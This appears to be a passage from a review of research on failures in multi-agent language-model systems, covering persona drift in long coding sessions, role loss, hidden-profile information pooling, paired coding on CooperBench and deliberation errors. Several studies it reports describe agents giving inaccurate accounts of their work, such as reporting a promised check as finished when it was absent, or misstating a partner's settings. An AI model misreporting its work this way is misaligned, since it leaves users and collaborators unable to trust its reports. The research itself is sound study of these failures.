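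Coding agents now work in sessions that last for hours. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 such sessions from volunteers. They copied the state of each session at several points and asked the copies unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best, without disturbing the original session. A model that says it has no preferences in a new chat may answer "Python" after a long session. A judge scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched an assistant's usual cautious manner, and the researchers compared them with replies given after meaningless filler of the same length.

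When Ding and colleagues gave one long session to 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Across the full collection, the change was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then declined slightly. Coding tools shorten the context when it gets too long, but this made almost no difference in 169 cases. These results do not look like the gradual loss of a persona.

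The effect is also smaller than its name suggests. Over all 57 sessions, the average drop was only 0.165 points according to the main judge, and the five judges disagreed about whether there was a drop at all. The models still identified themselves as AI assistants, but their manner and their willingness to state preferences changed. A programmer agent could change in this way, for example by saying it likes Python, and still identify as a programmer. Newer models are not always more stable. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted strongly, by 1.2 points, while GPT-6 hardly drifted.

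In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a more complete loss of role. "Paul" was a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. At regular intervals, it received an automatic message telling it to check whether anything needed its attention. After a series of these messages, its user greeted it on Discord, a chat service. The agent referred to Paul as somebody else and claimed it could not send messages there.

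The agent failed because of a software fault. The program sent Paul's role prompt when a session began but omitted it when the session resumed, although the whole conversation was still in the context. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated messages crowded out the persona, but the agent never failed in 46 tests with the role prompt in place, including an exact replay of the incident. In a controlled experiment, it failed in none of 20 sessions with the prompt on every turn and in 37 of 40 with the prompt on the first turn only. A single automatic message was enough to trigger the failure, and fifteen had no greater effect.

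Restoring the prompt returned the agent to the role of Paul in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it. The preceding conversation could also keep the agent in the role for a while. In 20 sessions without the prompt, the agent had just talked with a person in a conversation full of details about Paul, and it showed no confusion in any of them.

However, an agent that no longer seems confused may still have lost its role. Some agents that had lost Paul's prompt went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept the prompt did. An annotator who read the earlier messages would have had no reason to mark a failure. The results come from one model in one piece of software, but they show that a fault outside the model can cause role loss and that the loss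 may not be visible in the trace.

Restoring an agent's prompt may also come too late to bring back its original behavior. In a small experiment described in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent with a careful persona received a new description that made it quick and decisive, and stored memories of users who rewarded speed. After the original description was restored, the agent kept much of its decisive style.

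### What causes role loss

One proposed cause is that the role prompt's share of the context shrinks. A 50-word role prompt may be nearly all of an agent's context at the start. After twenty messages of 200 words each, it is about 1 per cent of the text, and the agent's partner wrote half of the rest. If a model follows whatever dominates its context, it should keep to its role less closely as the conversation grows.

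Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that averaged only 9.6 turns, so it usually began near the end, when the agents were settling the deal. At that point, the hotel's job is to confirm the booking, and the customer has little left to say. Either the length of the conversation or its stage could explain the late start. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 echoed in only a few conversations, around turns three and four.

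Two experiments suggest that context length alone does not explain the drift. Ding and colleagues found much less drift after filler than after a real session of the same length, and Paul kept its persona through fifteen automatic exchanges as long as the prompt was there. But none of these studies isolated the effect of burying a prompt under a long negotiation, which is different from removing it. A good test would pad the context with irrelevant text and keep the stage of the negotiation fixed.

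Another proposed cause is that a single model can continue either side of a dialogue, because its training text contains the words of both buyers and sellers. A model playing the customer may confirm the hotel's reservation because that line usually comes next, a mistake a human customer would make only if they forgot who they were. This can happen even when the two agents use different models, as the car negotiation shows.

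Shekkizhar and colleagues add that developers mostly train models to act as helpful assistants, a role much closer to a hotel clerk's than a guest's. This would explain why customers echoed more often than sellers, and it fits Paul's return to being Claude. However, comparing customers with sellers is not a fair test, because the researchers used only three seller agents and chose them partly for their low rates of echoing. They could test this better by having the same two models swap sides, or by training a model on the customer's role and checking whether it echoes less.

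The success of structured responses is consistent with either cause. Stating the role before each message puts it back at the end of the context, where it is hard to overlook, and also makes clear which agent writes next.

### Comparison with human organisations

People in organisations sometimes take on the outlook of those they deal with. A regulator may come to see things as the industry does, or a diplomat may start to argue the host country's case at home. This usually takes months or years, and friendship or the hope of a future job often plays a part. The regulator also still knows who their employer is. Ordinary office life has no equivalent of an agent that is assigned the role of a hotel guest and then welcomes itself to the hotel.

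The buyer's scoring rule gave it no reason to speak for the dealer, so a conflict of interest does not explain the lapse. A badly worded request does not explain it either. Role loss is therefore weak evidence on whether Wentworth or Dai is right about bureaucracies. People mostly do not have this problem, so it counts somewhat against the claim by Christiano and colleagues that copies of a model should find it easier than people to work together.

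The basic HCH tree is fairly well protected against role loss because every copy has the same job. In the variants with repeated exchanges, designers could restate each copy's role on every turn. This takes little effort and worked for Paul, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had its role prompt throughout and still echoed in most of its negotiations.

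## Information that one agent holds and the group never uses

An agent can do its assigned job and still fail to share a fact that its team needs. Annotators rarely mark this failure in traces, so experiments are a better way to study it. In the 1980s, the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus designed a group task suited to such experiments, called the hidden profile, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each of them alone holds.

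Suppose three agents must choose between options A and B, and every fact counts equally. All three know the same three facts in favour of A. Each also knows two facts in favour of B that neither of the others has. Each agent therefore prefers A, with three facts for it and only two for B. Together, however, they know six facts for B and still only three for A. If they vote before sharing what they know, they will all choose A, even though B is the better option.

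Discussion may not correct this, because three agents can bring up a shared fact but only one can bring up an unshared fact. If each agent has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning each fact it knows, a shared fact comes up 66 per cent of the time and an unshared one 30 per cent. On average, the discussion contains about 2 facts for A and 1.8 for B. An agent that kept an exact tally, including its own unspoken facts, would count an average of 3.2 facts for B and 3 for A, barely enough to switch to B. Real agents may instead argue for the option they currently prefer, in which case nobody mentions any of the six facts for B.

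A team can score low because its agents didn't share what they knew, or because they shared everything and reasoned badly. To distinguish the two, researchers also give all the facts to a single agent, a test they call the full-information condition. If that agent chooses B, the model can weigh the evidence, and the team most likely failed to exchange it. If the agent also chooses A, the model may be unable to solve the task.

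### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and selected the other 57 from 200 that they had GPT-4.1 write. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time when given only their own.

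In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate during heavy rain. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. A single fact is of little use, since the leader who knows about the truck, for example, has no reason to connect it with the evacuation until somebody mentions the fire.

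Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, using the same model for every agent in a team. They also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people. The scores below are the percentage of individual agents or people who chose correctly.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2 to 21.7 | 30.1 (average) | 80.7 (average) |
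| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |

The screening guaranteed GPT-4.1 a high full-information score on most of the tasks, but models from other companies also scored highly. Most of the models could solve the tasks alone but not in teams, so skill at the tasks did not ensure that a model was good at pooling information. Teams of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points below the model's own full-information score, and discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's results.

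The people had no reason to hide anything, because each earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group was correct. Discussion still closed only 54 per cent of the gap between their score before discussion and their score with full information, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-4.1. On these three tasks, GPT-4.1 was worse than people at gathering the facts through discussion, though it used a complete set of facts better than they did.

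Larger GPT-4.1 teams also did worse. After discussion, 51 per cent of agents chose correctly in teams of three, 32 per cent in teams of four and 2 per cent in teams of seven. Part of this decline is to be expected, because the instructions for writing the tasks require every private fact to be necessary, and larger teams have more facts to share. If each agent had an 80 per cent chance of mentioning its fact, a team of three would share all its facts 51 per cent of the time, and a team of seven 21 per cent. The measured decline is steeper, but each team size above four was tested on five tasks, and teams of six did better than teams of five.

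Prompting helped somewhat. On the three tasks that people also tried, asking for cooperation or step-by-step reasoning left GPT-4.1's score at 20 to 24 per cent. Li and colleagues raised it to 37 per cent by telling the agents that their information differed, and to 47 per cent by telling them to share everything. The standard prompt also asked for messages of one or two sentences, which may have worked against the instruction to share.

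### The Collaboration Tax

Agents in HiddenBench are normally not warned that they are missing information, but *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that are. Two copies of a model each receive part of a puzzle, such as a maze with about half of the squares replaced by question marks, and each is told that its partner has a different part. The 32 puzzles fall into three families. Spatial tasks mostly require finding a route, relational tasks require answering questions about structures such as a family tree, and constraint tasks require finding an arrangement that obeys rules, such as a meeting schedule.

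The collaboration tax is the difference in score between one agent with the whole puzzle and the pair. Sun and colleagues measured it for 11 models, with 50 runs of each puzzle. They also gave both partial views to one agent, which had to merge them itself.

| Task family | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 44% |
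| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 15% |

(The last column averages separate percentage losses, so it does not exactly match the others.)

A single agent can evidently merge two views easily. Between 80 and 86 per cent of the loss appears only when a second agent joins. Stronger models lost much less. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 with a copy of itself, while the weakest models lost about half of their solo score. GPT-5 variants did badly on HiddenBench. The results may differ because an agent can see from the question marks on a map exactly what to ask about.

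Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe 700 failed conversations, grouped the descriptions and arrived at four stages at which a pair can go wrong:

- An agent gives a false report of its own information. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to plan a route on a street map, and only one could see the walls. It listed six of them with the row and column swapped. Its partner, which had no walls on its own map, never questioned the list.
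- Neither agent asks for what it lacks. Two copies of GPT-4o mini each held six clues to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing one clue per message and stopped after seven messages, so at least five of the twelve clues never came up. They got 1 of 12 answers right.
- The agents never merge their views. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a maze agreed on the first move, and one of them then ended the conversation, with no combined map and no second move.
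- An agent acts before its partner has checked. In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that square, declared it clear and ended the conversation in the same message.

About two thirds of failed runs had at least two of these faults. A missing question was the most likely to occur alone, in 14 per cent of failed runs.

To find out which stage mattered most, Sun and colleagues added an instruction for each one. Agents had to cite the source of every figure, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute their partner's answer before the conversation could end. The researchers then left out one instruction at a time. The table gives the percentage of the original loss that each version recovered.

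| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27 | 41 | 53 | 38 |
| Without citing sources | 37 | −2 | 46 | 28 |
| Without asking | 12 | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| Without merging | 30 | 28 | 55 | 36 |
| Without checking | 2 | 3 | 29 | 10 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that each family of tasks has its own bottleneck: checking in spatial tasks, accurate reporting in relational tasks and asking in constraint tasks. The results only partly support this. Leaving out the instruction to check did the most damage overall, and in relational and constraint tasks it did nearly as much damage as leaving out the instruction for the supposed bottleneck. The estimates are also very imprecise. For relational tasks, all four instructions together recovered 41 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 3 to 79. Checking probably matters in every family, and asking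 probably matters in constraint tasks, but the experiment can't rank the stages much more finely.

### Three causes without a motive

The agent that holds a fact may not know that it matters. Li and colleagues tested this by having the software add everything an agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4 to 93 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they were shared.

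Stronger reasoning can make an agent worse at choosing which facts to share. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) let each agent share at most one private clue per round. Reasoning models, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, tended to share clues that supported the answer they already favoured. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, more often gave its team enough clues to find the answer, though it used them less well. An agent can share selectively without trying to hide anything, because it argues for the answer that its own facts support. In a hidden profile, that answer is usually wrong.

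The agent that needs a fact may not ask for it. In HiddenBench, it has little idea what to ask, although a leader could always ask whether anyone had news of the tunnel. Agents may also fail to ask when they have reason to think they are missing something. The two agents with the logic puzzle knew that each held clues, and the supervisor in MAST's phone example could see that its logins kept failing. Sun and colleagues found that pairs of different models asked more questions than pairs of the same model in spatial and relational tasks. Copies of a model may assume too much about each other, but the comparison covers only three pairings, all including GPT-4.1 Nano.

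A group may also settle on an answer before its members have shared all the relevant facts, and once everyone agrees, nobody has much reason to bring up another. Li and colleagues quote a weaker team member saying "I agree—let's choose East Town" while decisive facts were still private. Members of the best teams were more likely to say when a point was new to them and to ask for more. Extra time did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 agents scored 23 per cent after 15 rounds and 13 per cent after 20, a drop that could be due to chance.

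None of these causes requires a motive to hide information. The agents in a HiddenBench team run on the same model and share a goal, but still leave decisive facts unused, as Wentworth would expect. How much this result counts against Dai depends on how much of the loss a better protocol can recover.

### What better protocols recover

Li and colleagues tested a short protocol on the 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the baseline for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 17 per cent on these tasks but 55 per cent on the whole benchmark. The protocol still helped when compared with the higher baseline.

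Telling one agent in four to argue against the others was much less dependable. On three tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's score from 23 to 49 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent. The Gemini agents had been pooling their facts well, and the dissenter apparently disrupted this.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, put a controller in charge of the conversation. It does not answer the question itself. In each round:

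1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is.
2. The controller measures the group's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the discussion, how much the last message repeated or added, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence.
3. It chooses one of four requests: challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, give a new fact, or share evidence as a member who has said little.
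4. It sends a challenge or a request for an explanation to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and the other requests to the agent that has spoken least.

On HiddenBench, average accuracy across 12 models was about 26 per cent when agents spoke in a fixed order and 83 per cent under the simplest controller, which follows fixed rules. Single agents with all the facts averaged 70 per cent, but they voted without discussion, so the teams under the controller may have done better because they had more chances to reconsider. When Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most without the request to quiet members. This fits the finding that agents use facts well once they hear them.

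Babu and colleagues also calibrate the controller. The system tries every available request from the same point in a discussion and scores the results on the measures in step 2. A request's regret is how far its score falls below the best score. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest regret among the controller's choices in *n* earlier discussions, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the tolerated error rate. With 19 discussions and an α of 10 per cent, *k* is 18. If the new discussion is statistically like the old ones, the regret of the controller's next choice has at least a 90 per cent chance of staying within the threshold. If the regret exceeds the threshold, the system substitutes the best request.

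This guarantee covers only the score of the discussion in a single round, and Babu and colleagues state that it does not cover whether the final answer is correct. To calculate the regret, the system must already have tried every request, so it could simply pick the best one each time. Calibration made hardly any difference to accuracy. Over the same 12 models, the rule-based controller averaged 82.4 per cent without it and 83.0 per cent with it.

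The gains were smaller on a second set of tasks, about travel planning, where the rule-based controller raised the average from 50 to 65 per cent. Even agents that had all the facts reached only 37 per cent on these tasks, so much of the difficulty lay in the reasoning.

Shah's argument that copies can follow a better protocol than people do therefore has some support, at least for small teams with very little to disclose. A typical HiddenBench agent has one private fact, which fits in a sentence. An agent that has read 50,000 words of code cannot share all of it without defeating the purpose of dividing the work. It has to choose what to share, and in a basic HCH tree it would have to choose knowing only its own subquestion. A copy asked how much food a supply truck is carrying may learn that the truck is stuck in a tunnel, and leave this out because the question was about food.

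## Parallel work and broken commitments

The facts in a hidden-profile task stay the same while the agents talk, but when two agents write code at the same time, what each needs to know about the other keeps changing. Either may rename a function that its partner is about to use, or promise a change and not make it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well pairs of coding agents cope with this. The strongest models completed a little more than half as many tasks in pairs as alone.

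### Two features in one program

CooperBench contains 652 tasks in 12 open-source libraries and four programming languages. Each task consists of two new features for the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote tests for each feature, as well as joint solutions to check that the two features could coexist. Their separate solutions to the two features still conflict in 77 per cent of tasks, usually because both change the same part of the code.

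A run has four steps:

1. Each agent receives a description of its own feature and its own copy of the code. It cannot see its partner's feature or copy.
2. The agents work at the same time, with up to 100 actions each. They can message each other whenever they like, and a message appears in the recipient's next prompt.
3. Software merges the two sets of changes. If an ordinary merge does not produce a program that passes the tests, the software tries keeping both versions of the conflicting lines, and then has a small language model tidy up trivial conflicts.
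4. The software runs the tests for both features on the merged program. The pair succeeds only if the program passes them all.

The prompt contains a warning about the merge and an instruction for the agents to agree on exact files and line numbers. In the single-agent baseline, one agent implements both features. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, calculated from the counts Khatua and colleagues report.

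| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 5 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues give three figures for this coordination gap. They report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed about 25 per cent of the time in pairs, roughly half the single-agent rate. Their abstract gives an average loss of 30 per cent across all the models, but they do not show how they calculated it. In an appendix they combine the five models, weight every level of difficulty equally and get a loss of 41 per cent, which fits the table much better. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On the hardest tasks a single agent usually failed too, so pairs could not do much worse.

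A pair can also fail because one agent can't write its feature, so in a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone. Even the best models failed about half of these in pairs. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

The developers worked under the same constraints as the agents and mostly succeeded, so the models seem to be bad at using a channel that people find adequate. This matters for the dispute between Wentworth and Dai because a shortage of good interfaces does not fully explain the agents' failures. As in HiddenBench, conflicting interests do not explain them either.

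In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some decline would be inevitable if each new agent brought its own feature, because more features would have to work. If each feature were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, success would fall to about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The measured decline is steeper, as one would expect if each new agent has to coordinate with all the others. However, the tasks came from only three feature pools, and Khatua and colleagues give no single-agent results for three or four features.

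### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, yet removing the messaging tool barely changed their success rate. GPT-5 pairs completed 27.9 per cent of tasks with or without it. The five models averaged 17.1 per cent with messages and 17.6 per cent without.

The messages did have an effect when the software used only an ordinary merge. GPT-5 pairs then succeeded on 20.4 per cent of tasks if they could communicate and 13.9 per cent if they could not. The later merging steps removed this difference by fixing more of the programs from pairs that could not communicate. (Khatua and colleagues label these figures "merge success", but the figures after the last step match the pairs' success on the tests.) Software could therefore do afterwards much of what the agents achieved by talking.

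Merge conflicts depend on where each agent edits, and the agents could negotiate their edit locations quite well. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs when the first turn included a message with a plan, and in 51.5 per cent otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers (32.6 per run against 22.5) and sent more plans for each question they asked. These are only correlations, and easier tasks may allow better planning, but an early plan was associated with significantly fewer conflicts at seven of eight difficulty levels.

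Agents were much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, two agents each had to add a setting to a function that groups a list by some attribute, such as users by city. One agent's setting, off by default, treats "CA" and "ca" as different groups. The other's reverses the order of the groups. Both settings belong in the same line of code.

The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. To avoid a conflict, the partner added both settings to its own copy. It then reported that the setting for capital letters was on by default. Nobody corrected it, and the pair failed.

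Khatua and colleagues think one message stating the correct default would have prevented this. That seems optimistic, because they also report that the agent responsible for the setting had already said it should be off. The partner did not use the information, and the agent did not notice the mistake in its partner's report. Repeating the default might have helped, but so might having agents check their partners' messages against their own instructions.

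Khatua and colleagues found three kinds of effective coordination in successful runs, though all were rare. Some pairs divided the work and both confirmed the division, some agents reserved exact ranges of lines, and some offered their partner a choice between two complete plans. Each method makes an agent's intentions specific enough for its partner to act on without seeing the agent's copy of the code.

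### Broken promises and false beliefs about a partner

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down, and put the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation (42 per cent).** An agent explains what it is doing, but its partner acts as if that work did not exist. In one run, an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was adding, and the partner said where its code would go. The agent nevertheless proceeded as if its partner's code would not be there, and the merge failed.
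- **Commitment (32 per cent).** An agent does not do what it promised. One agent said that it would add a check at lines 100 to 104, to run before anything else in a function. It later reported the work as finished, with a tick, but the merged program did not contain the check.
- **Communication (26 per cent).** The agents fail to exchange what they need to make a decision. One asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never answered, and both continued on their own assumptions.

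With 50 runs, these percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 cases, so the order could easily change in a larger sample. Broken promises can also be hard to distinguish from other failures. In another run, one agent added two functions to a file while its partner rewrote a class in the same place. The software reported no conflicts, but the functions were missing from the merged program. Someone who saw only that program might think the agent had never written them.

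Duplicated work can look like rudeness. One agent had written a pattern for recognising GUIDs, a type of identification code, including the curly brackets around them. It warned its partner that adding the same code "WILL create a merge conflict". The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including its colleague's code. The merged program kept the partner's pattern, which left out the brackets, and the tests failed. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, comments that a human colleague would be unlikely to duplicate the code after such a warning because it would damage trust.

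A more charitable explanation is that an agent may duplicate its partner's work to avoid a merge conflict, since identical changes in both copies merge without one. The agent that added both settings to the grouping function did so for this reason. This can work only if the agent reproduces its partner's code exactly, which it must do without seeing that code.

Khatua and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training makes the problem worse. Developers train models to look for evidence and distrust claims they cannot verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them, but an agent with a separate copy of the code has to rely on such claims. The researchers suggest that agents paste the exact code they have agreed on into their messages, so that a partner has something to check. Improving the prompt helped only slightly, and according to Stanford HAI, the researchers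 expect the solution to come from training models to cooperate.

### Later results on CooperBench

Using newer models was not enough to close the gap. In a 47-task test reported in *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 tasks alone and 13 in the benchmark's ordinary pairs. This drop of half was about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

The same model solved 28 of the tasks in pairs under Relic, a system in which software enforces rules the agents adopted after earlier problems. That is two more than a single agent solved, a difference that could be chance, but the improvement from 13 to 28 is large. Du and colleagues tested the system as a whole on CooperBench, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rules.

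Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the full benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. Relic succeeded on 79 per cent of the other 469, a team with a lead member on 74 per cent, and ordinary pairs that shared code through git on 59 per cent. Git is a common program for tracking and combining code changes, and the released CooperBench software offers it as an option. These success rates are much higher than the original ones, but they cannot be compared directly because the tasks are different and the models may be too.

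The exclusions also mean that the original percentages may understate what agents can do. If no agent could pass the broken tasks, GPT-5's success rate on the rest would have been about 67 per cent alone and 39 per cent in pairs. The comparison between one agent and two is more reliable, because the relative loss would still be 42 per cent.

Agents can have access to shared code and still fail because they cannot use it. The later version of CooperBench lists trouble with version control tools such as git as one of the three main reasons for failure.

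### Working one after the other

If agents fail because they cannot see each other's work, letting one finish before the other starts should help. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested this with 155 pairs of programming tasks in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026). Unlike the agents in CooperBench, theirs represent developers who may not know about each other. In the basic condition, neither agent knows the other exists.

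In 85 of the pairs, the requirements are contradictory, here meaning that the obvious solutions clash but a joint solution exists. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants an option for descending order. Both agents replace the same line, although a single line could meet both requirements. The other 70 pairs are complementary. One agent might write a lookup function while the other writes code that uses its result. If the function returns a list and the other code is written for a dictionary, the changes merge without a conflict but the program fails.

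Mediratta and colleagues ran three open-weight models, each with two different coding tools, and averaged the six results. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final program met both requirements.

| Arrangement | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
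| One agent with both requirements | 60 | 72 | 62 | 86 |
| Orchestrator that delegates both | 46 | 59 | 58 | 77 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 19 | 53 | 16 | 57 |
| In parallel, aware but without messages | 19 | 58 | 26 | 60 |
| In parallel, with messages | 24 | 66 | 20 | 63 |
| In parallel, with messages and both requirements | 48 | 71 | 56 | 83 |
| One after the other | 60 | 71 | 54 | 77 |

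A single hand-off raised the open models' success rate from 19 to 60 per cent on contradictory requirements and from 53 to 71 per cent on complementary ones. It used about as many tokens as one agent doing everything. Opus 4.8 improved by similar amounts, though its gain on complementary requirements was not statistically significant.

Better coding skill would not have produced the same improvement. Mediratta and colleagues gave some parallel agents the tests for their own requirements, so each could correct its work before the merge. Working in parallel, the open models still met both contradictory requirements in only 32 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent for a single agent with the tests. In 58 per cent of Opus 4.8's failed parallel runs on contradictory requirements, both halves passed their own tests, but no merge of the two worked.

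The hand-off has limits. The open models' success on contradictory requirements fell from 60 to 46 per cent when the agents worked in the opposite order. Giving each agent a second turn almost doubled the cost and did not improve the results. On contradictory requirements, the later agent overwrote the earlier agent's work in 23 per cent of hand-offs. The earlier requirement survived in 37 per cent of runs with overwriting, compared with 73 per cent of runs without it.

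Showing agents the history of earlier edits increased overwriting from 15 to 30 per cent of hand-offs. Agents that saw the history knew another agent had made the edits, and they often compared those edits with their own requirement and replaced them as failed attempts. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same lines as existing behaviour and built on them.

Messages helped less than a hand-off. When requirements were contradictory, 88 per cent of Opus 4.8's conversations covered the shared part of the code, and 59 per cent reached a concrete agreement. But agents left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. This was partly because the software made agents check for messages themselves, whereas CooperBench puts messages into the next prompt.

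Some agents followed the agreed design, but their code still conflicted because they used different variable names or quotation marks. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that agents often try to keep their commitments, so "broken" may also be a misleading word for some of the failures in CooperBench.

### What the loss comes from

The hand-off both shows one agent the other's finished code and removes the need for a merge. Better merging software recovered only a small part of the loss, which suggests that seeing the code matters more than avoiding the merge, but that software was a small model with no knowledge of the requirements. A stronger test would give a capable agent both programs and both requirements to merge them after the parallel work had finished.

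Agents could also do well without seeing each other's code. When Mediratta and colleagues gave both agents both requirements, told them to solve the two problems together and let them exchange messages, Opus 4.8 did at least as well as it did with a hand-off. On contradictory requirements, it used 2.74 times as many tokens as a single agent. An agent in the ordinary messaging condition could have copied its whole requirement into its first message, much as Li and colleagues did automatically for the agents in HiddenBench.

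Knowing both requirements helped the agents partly because it led them to work less in parallel. In 85 per cent of conversations about contradictory requirements, they chose an owner for the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for runs without one. In 15 per cent of conversations, one agent did all the work and its partner withdrew.

These results are less damaging to HCH than the CooperBench failures alone would suggest. In a tree, the copy that asks two subquestions reads both answers and can notice that they clash. No agent in CooperBench has that role. The orchestrator in the table comes closer, because it knows both requirements and delegates the work. With the open models, it scored 13 or 14 points below a single agent, and with Opus 4.8 it scored 4 to 9 points below. Two unaware agents scored 19 to 46 points below a single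 agent.

Amplification can also use hand-offs, because H can include an earlier answer in a later question. Doing this throughout a large HCH tree would be extremely slow. If each copy of H asked ten questions one after another, the 1.1 billion copies in a ten-level tree would have to work one at a time. Iterated amplification avoids most of this delay, because each round of training adds only one level.

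## Early agreement among copies of one model

In a deliberating team, every agent gets the same question, whereas the coding agents in CooperBench each had a different feature to write. The designers hope that the agents will catch each other's mistakes. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although the agents don't have to take sides. Such teams often settle on a wrong answer and keep it no matter how long they talk. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes from the start.

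### How a deliberating team works

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested deliberating teams on questions such as this one. One party venue charges a flat $200, and food costs another $5 per guest. A second venue charges $25 per guest, including food. How many guests would make the costs equal? The answer is 10, but an agent that overlooks the food will say 8. A team of three would proceed as follows:

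1. Each agent answers alone and gives its reasons. Suppose that two say 8 and one says 10.
2. Each agent reads the other two answers and the reasons for them.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may be the same as its old one. The team repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds or until everyone agrees.
4. The most common answer becomes the team's answer.

A vote after step 1 would give 8. Discussion corrects the error if the two mistaken agents notice the $5 in their colleague's working, but if the third agent gives way to the majority, all three agree on the wrong answer.

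### Errors in successful and failed discussions

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied what goes wrong in these discussions. They ran 7,300 tasks, including programming problems and questions on medicine, finance and ethics. The teams usually had three, five or seven agents. The agents ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest current models. Most discussions could last up to five rounds, after which a moderator chose an answer if the agents still disagreed.

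Of the 3,543 tasks the teams got wrong, 3,211 went beyond the first round. Pitre and colleagues built a taxonomy from these 3,211 failures, using small OpenAI models for most of the labelling. The labels matched those of human annotators fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.91 for the six broad categories and 0.84 for specific errors.

The two most common specific errors were:

- **Persistent wrong framing (62 per cent of failed runs).** A correction or a competing interpretation appears, but the agents continue with the original flawed one. The party team would do this if it went on dividing $200 by $25 after somebody had mentioned the food.
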